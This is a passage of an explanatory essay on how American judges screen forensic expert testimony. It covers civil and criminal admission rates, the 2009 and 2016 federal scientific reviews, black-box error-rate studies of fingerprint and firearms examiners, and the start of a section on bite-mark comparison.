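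A more recent national survey by the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence (CSAFE), *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), found that most judges had received some training on forensic evidence since joining the bench, but none reported more than a week of it. Judges with more training were more likely to see themselves as gatekeepers and said they excluded a larger share of the evidence. This doesn't show that training made them stricter, since skeptical judges may be the ones who sign up for courses, or that they excluded the right evidence.

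In the same survey, judges underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than laypeople, lawyers and even some forensic practitioners did. They considered DNA the most reliable evidence, and bite marks and shoeprints the least. Judges seem to have absorbed some of the criticism of bite-mark comparison by 2021, decades after courts began admitting such evidence.

Judges who can't assess a study may look for other signs of quality. O'Brien, Hawkins and Loesch, in *Scientific Disciplines and the Admissibility of Expert Evidence in Courts*, analyzed 575 federal rulings on contested expert evidence and found that judges favored natural scientists. They suggest that nonspecialists use an expert's discipline as a shortcut. The shortcut has some merit, but it could lead a judge to put too much trust in a hair examiner who works with a microscope in a laboratory but has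 never taken a test with known answers.

There is still little research on how judges reach these decisions. *Judges' Daubert Decisions* (2024), a chapter in an academic handbook, states that "we know little about how judges fulfill their gatekeeping role." The two most direct tests are more than twenty years old, and the one that used planted flaws dealt with psychology rather than forensic comparison.

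### Why a weak screen can be worse than none

Jurors may trust an expert more because a judge let the expert testify. *The Gatekeeper Effect* (Schweitzer and Saks, 2009) reports two mock-trial studies in which participants read the same scientific evidence either as part of a trial or outside any courtroom setting. The studies also varied the quality of the evidence and the credibility of the expert. Participants who read the evidence as part of a trial were less critical of it and found it more persuasive.

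Telling participants that the judge had evaluated the evidence changed nothing. Schweitzer and Saks infer that people already assumed judges do this. That is plausible, but the formality of a trial may instead lend the expert authority, without participants thinking about the judge at all. Researchers could test between these explanations by telling some mock jurors that nobody had screened the expert.

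If Schweitzer and Saks are right, gatekeeping does harm when judges can't tell good experts from bad ones. Suppose 100 experts offer to testify and 50 use sound methods. A competent judge who admits 45 of the sound experts and 15 of the unsound ones raises the share of sound testimony from 50 percent to 75 percent, so jurors have reason to trust it more. A judge who can't tell them apart might admit 40 of each. The share is still 50 percent, but jurors believe the testimony more than they would have if nobody had screened it. In a criminal trial, this mostly benefits the prosecution's forensic experts, because the defense often has none.

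### What judges can learn during a case

Defenders of gatekeeping can reply that surveys measure judges' vocabulary more than their judgment, because a judge doesn't need to know what a confound is before a case begins. In a well-argued case, the lawyers explain the science in their briefs, each side's expert criticizes the other's, and the judge can ask questions and take weeks to decide. A judge who couldn't define falsifiability in a telephone survey may still understand when a lawyer points out that nobody has ever tested the method.

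This is a fair objection to the survey by Gatowski and colleagues, but it is weaker against Kovera and McAuliff, who gave judges a study to read and did not ask them to define anything. Even so, no opposing lawyer pointed out the flaw to those judges, and some might have understood it at once if one had. How much a judge learns therefore depends on whether the other side has the money and knowledge to explain such flaws, which the defense in a criminal case often lacks.

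Koehler calls *Daubert*'s guidance "sensible, but vague." He thinks judges should rely heavily on the broader scientific community, particularly on two national reports on forensic methods from 2009 and 2016. This would be easier than evaluating the studies themselves, because judges would only have to find a disinterested scientific body and follow its conclusions. Faigman considers better scientific training for judges "deeply unlikely" and would have independent scientists review the experts' reports for the court.

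### The Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence

The best-known reference work for judges is the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, produces it with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The first edition appeared in 1994 and the current fourth edition in December 2025. According to *After Republican complaints, judicial body pulls climate advice*, a news story about the new edition, the manual covers the process of science and topics such as statistics and DNA identification.

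Judges use the scientific reference manual. Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* (2026) quotes Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, who often read up on scientific evidence "to supplement, and sometimes to supplant," what lawyers told her. If a lawyer fails to raise the general problems with a method, a judge can learn about them from the manual, but not whether a particular examiner is right.

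The fourth edition included a new chapter on climate science, and 27 Republican state attorneys general demanded its removal on January 29, 2026. They called the chapter advocacy and complained that its two authors, both affiliated with a climate law center at Columbia University, had not consulted experts who disagreed with them. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026) reports that the Federal Judicial Center's director answered on February 6 with a one-sentence letter saying the center had omitted the chapter.

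The National Academies at first kept the chapter in their own online version. Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, said that an oversight committee and a separate group of anonymous reviewers, both including judges and scientists, had examined it. After President Trump also attacked the chapter, the Academy took it down in August pending an independent review. Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges' manual* (2026) quotes the Academy as saying the review concerned "the processes used to develop the chapter." The Academy said it was not questioning the validity of climate science.

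A second complaint, in Goldberg and Appel's *Judicial Science Manual Under Fire* (2026), is that scientists with direct ties to plaintiffs' lawyers drafted parts of the new edition. Goldberg and Appel are law firm attorneys and were writing for an advocacy group, so they have interests of their own, but a judge would want to know about the scientists' ties.

Gertner and Faigman defend choosing recognized experts as authors and see no duty to give equal space to fringe views. Faigman argues that a chapter on the measles vaccine would not need a contribution from people who oppose vaccination. That seems right, but someone has to decide which views are fringe, and the judges who most need the manual are the least able to check that decision. They have to trust the institutions behind the manual, one of which dropped a chapter eight days after politicians complained.

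## Why expert challenges succeed more often in civil than in criminal cases

In American courts, companies sued for damages often persuade judges to exclude the other side's experts. Criminal defendants seldom do, although most courts apply the same rule in civil and criminal cases. Judges who cannot assess an expert's science could err by admitting too much or excluding too much, and which error they make seems to depend on who offers the expert.

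### The success rates

The most detailed count is an old one by Risinger (2000), whose *Navigating Expert Reliability* examined nearly 1,600 opinions that cited *Daubert* between July 1993 and August 1999. He read every criminal case himself, and an assistant read half of the civil ones. The table shows how often each kind of challenge to an expert succeeded.

| Court | Criminal defendants against prosecution experts | Prosecutors against defense experts | Civil defendants against plaintiffs' experts | Civil plaintiffs against defense experts |
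|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal appeals | 6 of 67 (9%) | 44 of 54 (81%) | nearly two-thirds | slightly over half |
| Federal trial courts | 1 of 12, in part | 28 of 42 (67%) | nearly two-thirds | under half |
| State courts | 50 of 211 (24%) | about three-quarters of 70 | 40% | about 40% |

Criminal defendants gained even less than these figures suggest. Of the six federal appeals they won against prosecution experts, only one ended in a reversal because the method, a portable breath test, was unreliable. In three others, the expert had gone beyond his or her expertise, but the court ruled that the mistake made no difference to the verdict. Of the 54 complaints that a trial judge had wrongly excluded a defense expert, Risinger found only one that won a new trial on that ground.

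State prosecutors lost more often, about a quarter of the time. The defense victories were concentrated in cases involving DNA evidence, an eye-movement test for drunkenness, or psychological testimony that a witness showed the typical signs of abuse. All three were fairly new to the courts.

*Daubert* also led to far more civil litigation over experts. As a rough baseline, Risinger counted opinions that cited *Frye* in the six years before *Daubert*. In the federal trial courts, criminal opinions rose from 12 to 65 and civil ones from 17 to 584. A 2005 article by Peter Neufeld that critics often cite gives the same totals for criminal challenges as Risinger, so it is probably not an independent count.

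Two other studies looked for changes over time. Jennifer Groscup and colleagues (2002) studied reported criminal cases in state and federal courts. According to Giannelli (2018), in *Forensic Science*, they found that *Daubert* had not affected how often courts admitted expert testimony, at trial or on appeal. Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill (2001) analyzed federal trial court opinions in civil cases for RAND, a research organization, and found that judges had become stricter. More plaintiffs lost without a trial because a judge had excluded their experts, and in half of those cases the excluded evidence concerned the cause of the injury.

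In *The Myth of the Reliability Test*, Garrett and Fabricant (2018) studied states that had adopted the reliability wording of Rule 702. From more than 850 criminal rulings issued up to late 2017, they selected the 229 that quoted this wording and said at least something about it. Sixteen held that a prosecution expert should not have testified, and 34 upheld the exclusion of a defense expert. The 229 rulings include disputes over defense experts, so 16 out of 229 is not quite a success rate. Fabricant worked for the Innocence Project, which represents people it believes were wrongly convicted, but the article lists every ruling so readers can check the count.

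All of these counts predate the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, and the two criminal appeals in Mickus and colleagues' review are too few to show whether the new wording has changed anything.

### Challenges that nobody makes

Money is the most obvious explanation. A company facing a large damages claim can pay several scientists to challenge the plaintiff's evidence, while most criminal defendants rely on a lawyer paid by the state. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court required states to provide a psychiatrist for a poor defendant whose sanity was a serious issue at trial. In *Caldwell v. Mississippi*, decided the same year, it upheld a refusal to pay for fingerprint and ballistics experts because the defendant had not explained how they would help, though a lawyer may need an expert to explain that.

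None of the counts included what either side spent, so the evidence on money is indirect. In the federal trial court opinions, prosecutors challenged defense experts 42 times and defendants challenged prosecution experts only 12 times, even though prosecutors call most of the forensic experts. In the state court opinions, defendants brought more of the challenges, but most of those opinions came from appeals, which convicted defendants bring. Researchers could test whether money helps explain the gap between civil and criminal cases by checking whether wealthy criminal defendants win more of their challenges.

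Limited disclosure makes experts harder to challenge in criminal cases. In a federal civil suit, a hired expert normally has to write a detailed report, and the other side can question the expert under oath before trial. Criminal defendants ordinarily can't question experts before trial. A 2022 amendment required fuller written disclosure in federal criminal cases but didn't give the defense a general right to this questioning. Garrett and Fabricant describe a Delaware firearms examiner who had not documented the comparison and could not remember the reasons for the conclusion. The state's supreme court still upheld the testimony, partly because the defense had exposed the examiner's poor memory on cross-examination, although this gave jurors no way to check the comparison itself.

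A defendant who pleads guilty, as most convicted defendants do, usually gives up any hearing on the expert. *Forensic Fail*, an article in the judges' journal *Judicature*, argues that judges should be more careful because jurors will rarely get to test the evidence. Pleas help explain why defendants bring so few challenges, but they explain less about why the remaining ones fail. If prosecutors offer generous deals when their forensic evidence is weak, the cases that reach a hearing will tend to have stronger evidence. Civil suits also settle, however, and a company with a strong challenge may refuse to settle until the judge has ruled on it.

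Even when there is a trial, the defense lawyer may not object. Beecher-Monas (2009), in *Reality Bites*, finds that courts admitted most bite-mark testimony without challenge, and quotes another scholar's view that defense lawyers are generally unprepared to contest scientific evidence. Without an objection, appeals courts apply an even stricter standard for reversal or refuse to consider the point. This happened in two of the federal fingerprint appeals that Garrett and Fabricant review, because the defendants had not properly raised reliability at trial.

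### How earlier rulings replaced testing

Kentucky's rulings on hair comparison followed a common pattern. A court admits a method without seeing any test of it, later courts cite the ruling, and after enough citations the method looks validated.

In 2001 the Seventh Circuit found that fingerprint evidence satisfied the error-rate factor because an examiner had testified that the rate was "essentially zero." Two years later, the Fourth Circuit relied on the long history of admission and on assurances from fingerprint experts, though a dissenting judge pointed out that the government had offered no record of testing. In 2004 the Third Circuit acknowledged that testing was lacking but gave weight to "implicit testing" in decades of casework, although examiners rarely learn whether they were right. The Eleventh Circuit agreed with the other circuits in 2005, and by 2015 the D.C. Circuit thought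 that courts could take admissibility for granted. Garrett and Fabricant report that by then every federal appeals court except the Second Circuit had considered the admissibility of fingerprint evidence, and that none had applied the two reliability requirements in Rule 702.

This reliance on precedent can continue after the law changes. Louisiana adopted the reliability wording in 2014. In a 2017 appeal, the defense challenged firearms testimony by citing a 2009 National Academy of Sciences report that criticized forensic science. The trial judge had held a long hearing on the method. The appeals court discussed error rates but relied on Louisiana decisions that predated the new rule and treated an examiner's training and experience as support for reliability. Of the 229 state rulings that Garrett and Fabricant collected, 41 rested mainly on precedent.

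Beecher-Monas cites a New Jersey ruling that found bite mark evidence reliable because thirty states had admitted it. Giannelli quotes Saks's observation that forensic dentists had doubted whether they could identify a biter until the courts' acceptance apparently convinced them. This makes the general acceptance test circular, because the dentists got their confidence from the courts, which then treated it as evidence.

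Beecher-Monas identifies DNA testing as the exception in criminal cases, because judges routinely examined whether the technique was valid. Relying on one of those rulings saves time and loses little. But a citation alone doesn't show whether the earlier judge looked at any data, so a later judge has to read the old opinion to find out.

### Appeals and judges' reluctance

Many state appeals courts defer to trial judges' rulings on experts, much as *Joiner* requires of federal appeals courts. Even when an appeals court finds a mistake, the harmless-error rule lets the conviction stand if the court thinks the mistake did not affect the verdict. In a 2017 North Carolina case, a fingerprint examiner could explain her conclusion only by pointing to her training and experience. The appeals court held that the judge should not have admitted the testimony, but it upheld the conviction because other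 evidence tied the defendant to the crime.

Appeals courts can reasonably decline to repeat a trial over a trivial mistake, but to call a false match harmless, judges have to guess how jurors would have viewed the other evidence without it. An impressive expert may have made that evidence look stronger. Harmless-error rulings also weaken the incentive to screen experts, because the conviction stands even when the appeals court agrees that the testimony should have been excluded. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, has written that a busy trial judge can cite decades of case law to refuse a hearing and count on the appeals court to accept the decision.

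Appeals courts should in principle defer equally to trial judges in civil and criminal cases, but the National Academy of Sciences' 2009 report found that they seemed more willing to second-guess trial judges in civil cases. Shooter (2019), in *100 Years of the National Research Council*, examined 644 criminal appeals decisions that cited the Academy's reports on forensic science. She identified precedent, deference to other courts and a wish for finality as recurring themes. Many courts had therefore read or at least heard of the criticism, so ignorance of it can't be the whole explanation.

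Judges may also be reluctant to weaken prosecutions. Judicature (2019) describes courts as "highly reluctant" to exclude forensic methods that have become integral to criminal investigations. Excluding one plaintiff's theory about a chemical affects a few lawsuits, but a ruling against fingerprint or firearms comparison could unsettle thousands of convictions. Other evidence may also convince the judge that the defendant is guilty. These motives are plausible, but judges seldom write them down, and this explanation has the least direct evidence.

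Georgia law set an explicit double standard, requiring expert testimony to be reliable in civil suits but not in criminal prosecutions. The state supreme court upheld the law in 2008, holding that parties in civil and criminal cases were not similarly situated. The legislature ended the difference in 2022.

### How much of the gap is real

Risinger cautioned that his figures did not show whether any particular ruling was wrong, and that prosecutors might simply offer better experts than anyone else.

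The gap in the federal appeals courts is the weakest evidence, because it could arise even if those courts treated everyone alike. Suppose they uphold 90 percent of rulings on experts. Convicted defendants mostly appeal rulings that admitted prosecution experts, so they would win about 10 percent of the time, close to the 9 percent Risinger found. Suppose also that 70 of every 100 civil appeals come from plaintiffs whose experts the trial judge excluded, and 30 from companies that failed to get an expert excluded. The companies would win 63 of the first group and three of the second, or 66 percent, which is about what he found. These inputs are invented, but they show that the gap could come entirely from how trial judges had ruled.

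In the 12 challenges to prosecution experts that Risinger counted in federal trial courts, no judge completely excluded the expert, whereas judges in civil cases rejected nearly two-thirds of the plaintiffs' experts who were challenged. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because if judges had excluded prosecution experts at the civil rate, the probability of no exclusions in 12 independent challenges would be about three in a million.

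Selection is a more serious problem. A judge who excludes a plaintiff's only expert often ends the lawsuit and has to explain why, while a judge who lets the expert testify may write very little. The published civil exclusion rate is therefore probably higher than the true rate. The same should be true of the criminal rate, since Risinger thought that almost any total exclusion of a prosecution expert would have produced an opinion.

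The expert testimony challenged in civil and criminal cases also differs. Many civil challenges concern a new theory about what caused an illness, as in *Daubert* and *Joiner*. At least 46 of the 229 state rulings involved DNA, drug tests or blood alcohol, which rest on established biology and chemistry, so prosecutors deserved to win many of these disputes. Prosecutors also had good reason to object to some defense experts, such as those offering lie-detector results.

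Differences in the cases could plausibly explain the whole gap in state courts, where defendants won 24 percent of their challenges in criminal cases and 40 percent in civil ones. They probably explain part of the much larger gap in federal trial courts, but are unlikely to explain all of it. Comparing experts from similar fields offers a partial check. Among 53 state rulings on psychological testimony, courts excluded defense experts six times out of eleven and a prosecution expert only once. Even this comparison is skewed, because a convicted defendant can appeal the exclusion of an expert and a prosecutor usually can't.

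Judges' stated reasons are a better guide than the success rates to whether prosecutors won because their experts' methods were sound. If that was why they won, judges could have cited studies showing that the methods were sound. Garrett and Fabricant found that judges mostly cited earlier rulings, the expert's credentials and general acceptance, and that very few mentioned the national reports on forensic science.

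In 2015, a federal judge handling a wrongly convicted man's civil rights suit noted that bite-mark analysis had a 63 percent error rate in one study, and doubted that such testimony could satisfy Rule 702. The judge did not have to rule on the question, because no one was seeking to use bite-mark evidence in that case. Four months later, a Florida judge in a criminal case had to decide whether to admit bite-mark testimony under a state rule with the same wording. The judge knew about the 63 percent figure but admitted the testimony, reasoning that for a "comparison-based science" the lack of studies was "not an accurate indicator of its reliability."

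## How the accuracy of a forensic method is measured

The Florida judge who admitted bite-mark testimony assumed that a comparison made by eye could be reliable even without studies to show it. Scientists who reviewed forensic methods for the federal government in 2009 and 2016 disagreed. The 2016 group also explained how to test whether a method is reliable, which is to give examiners samples whose true source the researchers know and count the mistakes. A judge can use the result without understanding what an examiner sees through a microscope, although counting the mistakes has proved harder than it sounds.

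### The 2009 report

In 2006 Congress authorized the National Academy of Sciences to study forensic science. The Academy appointed a committee of scientists, statisticians, judges and legal scholars, with Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge, as co-chair. *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, the committee's 2009 report, covered the training, resources, standards and methods of crime laboratories.

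The committee concluded that scientists had rigorously tested only one method, nuclear DNA analysis, and shown that it could consistently link a sample to a particular person with a high degree of certainty. Giannelli lists the common methods that fell short, including fingerprint, firearms, handwriting, hair and bite-mark comparison. For most of these, the committee found a lack of evidence. For example, nobody had properly measured how often fingerprint examiners were right, so the committee did not conclude that they were usually wrong.

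The committee also proposed a new federal agency, the National Institute of Forensic Science, to set and enforce standards independently of police and prosecutors, but Congress never created it. In 2013 the Justice Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, set up an advisory commission instead, and NIST took on a group of committees that write standards for each discipline. Koehler reports that Attorney General Jeff Sessions ended the commission in 2017 by declining to renew its charter. The standards committees can help examiners work consistently, but examiners can still get wrong answers when they apply a method consistently.

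### The 2016 review and its two-part test

In 2015 President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, or PCAST, what else scientists could do to strengthen forensic evidence. Its members were leading scientists and engineers, none of whom had served on the 2009 committee. They reviewed more than 2,000 papers and consulted a panel that included nine current or former federal judges. Their report dealt only with feature comparison, in which an examiner compares the visible features of two items to judge whether they share a source.

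PCAST divided validity into two parts, each matched to a requirement of Rule 702. A method has foundational validity if studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured rates that suit its intended use. "Repeatable" means that an examiner who sees the same samples again gives the same answer, and "reproducible" means that different examiners agree. Validity as applied requires the examiner in a case to have shown in tests that he or she can use the method, to have followed it in that case, and to claim no more than the studies support.

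How to test a forensic method depends on how much judgment it involves. DNA analysis of a single person's sample follows precise steps, so scientists can check each one separately. They can't check a firearms examiner's subjective judgments this way, so PCAST called for black-box studies, in which many examiners judge samples of known origin and researchers record only whether the answers are right. It wanted more than one such study for each method, and it held that experience, certification and professional consensus could not replace them.

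| Method | Verdict in 2016 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person, or a simple mixture of two | Valid | Scientists had tested every step, though laboratories can still mix up samples |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Valid only within limits | Some software worked for three people if the smallest share was at least 20 percent; examiners' own judgment was not reliable |
| Fingerprints | Valid | Two black-box studies, with more false matches than jurors would expect |
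| Firearms | Not yet valid | Only one properly designed study |
| Shoeprints, matched to one particular shoe | Not valid | No proper studies |
| Bite marks | Far from valid | High error rates, and little prospect of improvement |
| Hair | No full evaluation | The studies that the Justice Department cited did not show validity |

### The objections

The Justice Department responded on the day the report came out, saying that the council had overlooked numerous published studies that seemed to meet the council's own criteria. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) reported that when it asked to see these studies, twenty-six organizations and individuals replied and cited more than 400 papers, most of which the council had already read. In late December the department told the council that it had no additional studies to offer.

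Examiners' organizations objected more broadly that testing was not the only way to establish validity. Koehler quotes a regional association that wanted examiners' experience and daily observation to count, and the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), which pointed to decades of validation and proficiency studies. Experience is a poor substitute for testing because casework gives examiners little feedback, and most proficiency tests are weaker evidence than they appear. Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019), in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, describe a typical commercial fingerprint test as having 11 or 12 fairly easy items, on which most participants score 100 percent. People who are not examiners can take the test, and colleagues may work out the answers together.

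A committee of fingerprint specialists compared forensic science with medicine, where doctors often treat patients based on experience. PCAST answered that a patient consents to treatment and stands to benefit from it, while the law requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods. The specialists' better argument was that black-box studies would use up the funds for research into how examiners reach their decisions, which could eventually lead to more objective methods. The council agreed that this research now deserved priority for fingerprint comparison, because researchers had already measured its accuracy. It said practitioners of an untested method should either test it or stop testifying and develop an objective replacement.

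Firearms specialists defended closed-set studies, an older design that the council had rejected. In these studies, every bullet comes from one of the guns provided. An examiner might receive ten pistols and ten bullets, one fired from each, and after matching nine could match the tenth by elimination. PCAST found that such studies had underestimated false matches and inconclusive answers by a factor of more than 100. The specialists replied that examiners often begin real cases by sorting a set of bullets. That is true, but a jury wants to know whether the defendant's pistol fired the bullet, and the pistol that did may not be among those examined.

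### The Mayfield error and the study that followed

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people. Spanish police found a partial fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image to the FBI, whose computer search returned a list of similar prints, including one from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners and a court-appointed independent examiner declared a match. The FBI held Mayfield for two weeks, until the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man. An international committee later found that confirmation bias, the tendency to confirm what one already suspects, had contributed to the mistake.

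Four skilled examiners had agreed on a wrong answer, and nobody could say how often that happened. Bradford Ulery and colleagues, working at the FBI Laboratory and at Noblis, a nonprofit research company, set out to measure it and published their results in 2011. Hendricks and Neumann (2019), in *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies in forensic science*, reproduce the full counts. The study worked like this:

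1. The researchers prepared 744 pairs of fingerprints, each with one print like those from crime scenes and one clear print from a known person. They knew which pairs came from the same finger. They aimed for the range of quality found in casework and included pairs like those that a database search produces.
2. They recruited 169 examiners and gave each about 100 pairs, without saying which ones matched.
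3. The examiner first decided whether the crime-scene print was clear enough to use. In 3,947 of 17,121 answers, it was not.
4. If it was, the examiner compared the two prints and answered that they came from the same finger, that they came from different fingers, or that the comparison was inconclusive.
5. The researchers checked the answers against the truth.

In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers where examiners considered the crime-scene print clear enough for an identification, they wrongly declared six matches, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. In 8,189 comparisons of prints from the same finger, they wrongly excluded 611, a false-negative rate of 7.5 percent. Missed matches can also harm innocent people, when the print would have led to somebody else.

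About seven months later, 72 of the examiners judged 25 of their earlier pairs again. Luby and colleagues report that the examiners reached the same decision as before on 90 percent of the pairs from the same finger and 86 percent of the pairs from different fingers.

A study by the Miami-Dade police laboratory in Florida found a false-positive rate of 4.2 percent, or about 1 in 24, compared with the 1 in 604 that PCAST gave for the FBI study. PCAST cautioned that flaws in the studies might explain part of the difference, but a judge who looks for the error rate of fingerprint comparison will still find two published rates that differ by a factor of 25.

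### How to count an inconclusive answer

Suppose researchers give firearms examiners 1,000 pairs of cartridge cases, with the two cases in each pair fired from different pistols. The examiners correctly exclude 590 pairs, wrongly declare 10 matches and call the other 400 inconclusive. The false-positive rate depends on how the researchers count the inconclusive answers.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | False-positive rate |
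|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 10 of 600 | 1.7% |
| Count them as correct | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| Count them as errors | 410 of 1,000 | 41% |

All three figures come from one sample of examiners, and another sample might make more errors by chance. An upper confidence bound accounts for this possibility. If examiners make no mistakes in 100 comparisons, their true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, because at that rate about one study in twenty would find no errors. The same calculation for 10 errors in 600 comparisons gives an upper bound of 2.8 percent, or about 1 in 36.

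This method assumes that every answer is independent, like separate tosses of a coin. Hendricks and Neumann object that they are not, because one examiner gives many of the answers and several examiners see the same pair. When they reanalyzed the FBI fingerprint data with a method that allowed for this, they got similar error rates but much wider ranges of uncertainty. They also criticize PCAST for saying that a rate "could be as high as" some figure without giving the probability that it is.

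Leaving out inconclusive answers barely changes the error rate when such answers are few and errors are rare. In the FBI fingerprint study, it changes the false-positive rate from 1 in 680 to 1 in 604, the figure that PCAST used. But counting inconclusive answers as errors would raise the rate to 11 percent.

How a study counts inconclusive answers matters much more for firearms, where examiners give many of them. In 2016 PCAST accepted only one firearms study, from the Ames Laboratory, a federal research laboratory in Iowa. PCAST gave its false-positive rate as 1 in 66, with an upper bound of 1 in 46. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2023) describes a larger, later study by the FBI and Ames, in which 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons. Their false-positive rates were 0.66 percent for bullets (about 1 in 152) and 0.93 percent for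 cartridge cases (about 1 in 108). Part of the apparent improvement comes from how the rates were calculated. PCAST left inconclusive answers out of the total, while the later study kept them in, as if they were correct.

Those who count inconclusive answers as correct argue that an examiner who declines to decide has not accused anyone. Critics answer that people who know they are being tested can avoid mistakes by answering "inconclusive" to hard questions. The company that runs the main commercial proficiency tests scored inconclusive answers as errors until about 1998. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, cite court testimony suggesting that it stopped partly because error rates in firearms comparison were high.

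A third view is that inconclusive answers contain information. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of 228 firearms examiners, found that definite answers were rarely wrong but a substantial share of all answers were inconclusive. Examiners gave inconclusive answers more often when the cartridge cases came from different guns. An inconclusive result is therefore weak evidence in the defendant's favor, although a jury may well think it means nothing.

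For an innocent defendant, the most important error rate is how often examiners declare a match when the guns are different. In the invented example, 10 in 1,000 is a fair estimate if examiners call comparisons inconclusive as often in casework as they do in tests. If they do so less often in casework, some of the 400 inconclusive comparisons would become false matches, and the test cannot show how many. The 41 percent figure is the worst case, in which all 400 become false matches. Researchers could measure the rate in casework by slipping test samples into it, but few laboratories allow this.

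### Volunteers and missing answers

Khan and Carriquiry, two statisticians, question how black-box studies choose their participants, a problem that remains however researchers count inconclusive answers. Researchers who want to generalize from a sample usually choose its members at random. As far as Khan and Carriquiry know, every black-box study has instead used volunteers, who may be more skilled or confident than colleagues who don't volunteer.

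The FBI and Ames study accepted only AFTE members who worked for accredited public laboratories in the United States, and it excluded the FBI's own examiners to avoid a conflict of interest. Khan and Carriquiry collected the résumés of 60 firearms experts from court records. Only 38 percent were both current AFTE members and public employees, although courts do not require experts to be either.

Many volunteers also leave questions unanswered. In a study of palm prints, 328 examiners enrolled, but only 185 gave at least one decision about a pair from different people. Those 185 completed 63 percent of the different-person comparisons they were assigned. Missing answers do little harm if they are missing by chance, but they can hide errors if error-prone examiners skip more questions. In this study, examiners outside the United States made half of the false matches. They were 19 percent of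 the examiners Khan and Carriquiry could analyze, but 29 percent of those who skipped more than half of their questions. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 5 percent of the time. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories showed a similar pattern, but two other traits linked to errors did not, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Khan and Carriquiry simulated a study modeled on the FBI and Ames bullet comparisons, with about 18 percent of the answers missing, to show how much missing answers could affect the error rate. In one version, examiners skipped 87 percent of the comparisons they would have got wrong. The error rate was 0.7 percent among the remaining answers, the same as in the real study, but 3.6 percent for the complete set.

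The best reply comes from data the FBI study's researchers released later. Every examiner in the data had answered either all or half of the assigned comparisons, and all the false matches came from examiners who had answered all of them. Khan and Carriquiry acknowledge that their simulation does not fit this pattern. The pattern looks more like busy people failing to return a second packet than like people avoiding hard questions. Defenders can add that the researchers deliberately chose difficult guns and ammunition, and that nobody checked the examiners' answers, as a second examiner often would in a laboratory. The true error rate in casework could therefore be lower than the study's.

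This reply weakens the claim that the published rates are too low, but it doesn't make them reliable estimates for a whole discipline, because nobody knows how the examiners who didn't volunteer would have done. The average also hides large differences between examiners. In the bullet comparisons, 10 of the 173 examiners made all 20 false matches. A court would learn more from the testifying examiner's own test record than from an average over volunteers.

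### What courts have done with the numbers

PCAST's 2016 verdict on firearms is out of date because it depended on there being only one proper study. PCAST had said that validity should require at least two, and there are now more. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, a 2025 paper on fingerprint comparison, points out that lawyers and laboratories have begun to ask how much research is enough. According to Khan and Carriquiry, when defendants dispute a method's error rate, judges nearly always find it low enough to favor admission, often relying on black-box studies. The FBI and Ames results reached courtrooms before any journal had reviewed them.

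The best-known exception is *Abruquah v. State*, which the Supreme Court of Maryland decided in June 2023. At Kobina Abruquah's murder trial, a firearms examiner had testified without qualification that bullets from the scene came from a gun that Abruquah acknowledged was his. The court held that the research could support a conclusion that marks on bullets were consistent or inconsistent with a particular gun, but could not reliably support an unqualified statement that the gun had fired them. Unlike the North Carolina court that upheld a conviction despite inadmissible fingerprint testimony, the Maryland court found that admitting the testimony was not a harmless error and ordered a new trial.

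The vote was four to three, and Newsday reports that the majority did not question that firearms identification is generally reliable. As a compromise, the ruling let examiners keep testifying but limited what they could say. That seems a sensible reading of studies in which examiners were usually right but sometimes wrong, but "consistent with" gives jurors no idea how many other guns would also be consistent, or how often examiners make mistakes. PCAST had asked examiners to report the error rate, which would have given jurors more information.

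AFTE objected that the court had overlooked the foundations of the discipline, reduced the role of jurors and given only vague guidance on what counts as unqualified testimony. The complaint about vagueness has some merit, because trial judges have had to work out which phrases are acceptable. Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025) describes one such case, a murder trial that began days after *Abruquah*. An examiner linked two crime scenes by testifying that one unknown gun "could not be excluded" as the source of the evidence from both. In August 2025 a Maryland appeals court held that this wording was proper.

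## Bite-mark and microscopic hair comparison

Courts that admitted bite-mark and microscopic hair comparison had almost no studies in which examiners had judged samples of known origin, whereas the Maryland court had several when it limited firearms testimony. Both methods helped send people to death row, and DNA testing later showed that examiners using each method had implicated the wrong person.

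### What a bite-mark examiner does

Forensic dentists, or forensic odontologists, identify the dead after fires and plane crashes by comparing teeth with dental records. Saks, Albright and colleagues (2016) point out in *Forensic bitemark identification* that this usually involves a full set of teeth, X-rays and a short list of possible names. Some forensic dentists also try to identify who left a bite mark on a victim's skin. For this, they have only the marks of a few front teeth, on a surface that stretches, and the biter could be almost anyone.

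The dentist first decides whether the injury is a human bite. A clear bite mark has two facing arcs of small bruises or cuts, but many are just a vague patch of bruising. The dentist photographs the injury beside a ruler and makes a plaster cast of the suspect's teeth. Often, the dentist then traces the cast's biting edges onto a clear sheet and lays it over a life-size photograph of the injury. If the outlines seem to agree, the dentist decides how strongly to link the suspect to the bite. No rule sets how many points must agree, or how large a difference the dentist may attribute to movement of the skin.

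Bite-mark comparison can identify someone only if people's front teeth differ from one another, skin records those differences, and examiners can read them.

### Teeth, skin and examiners

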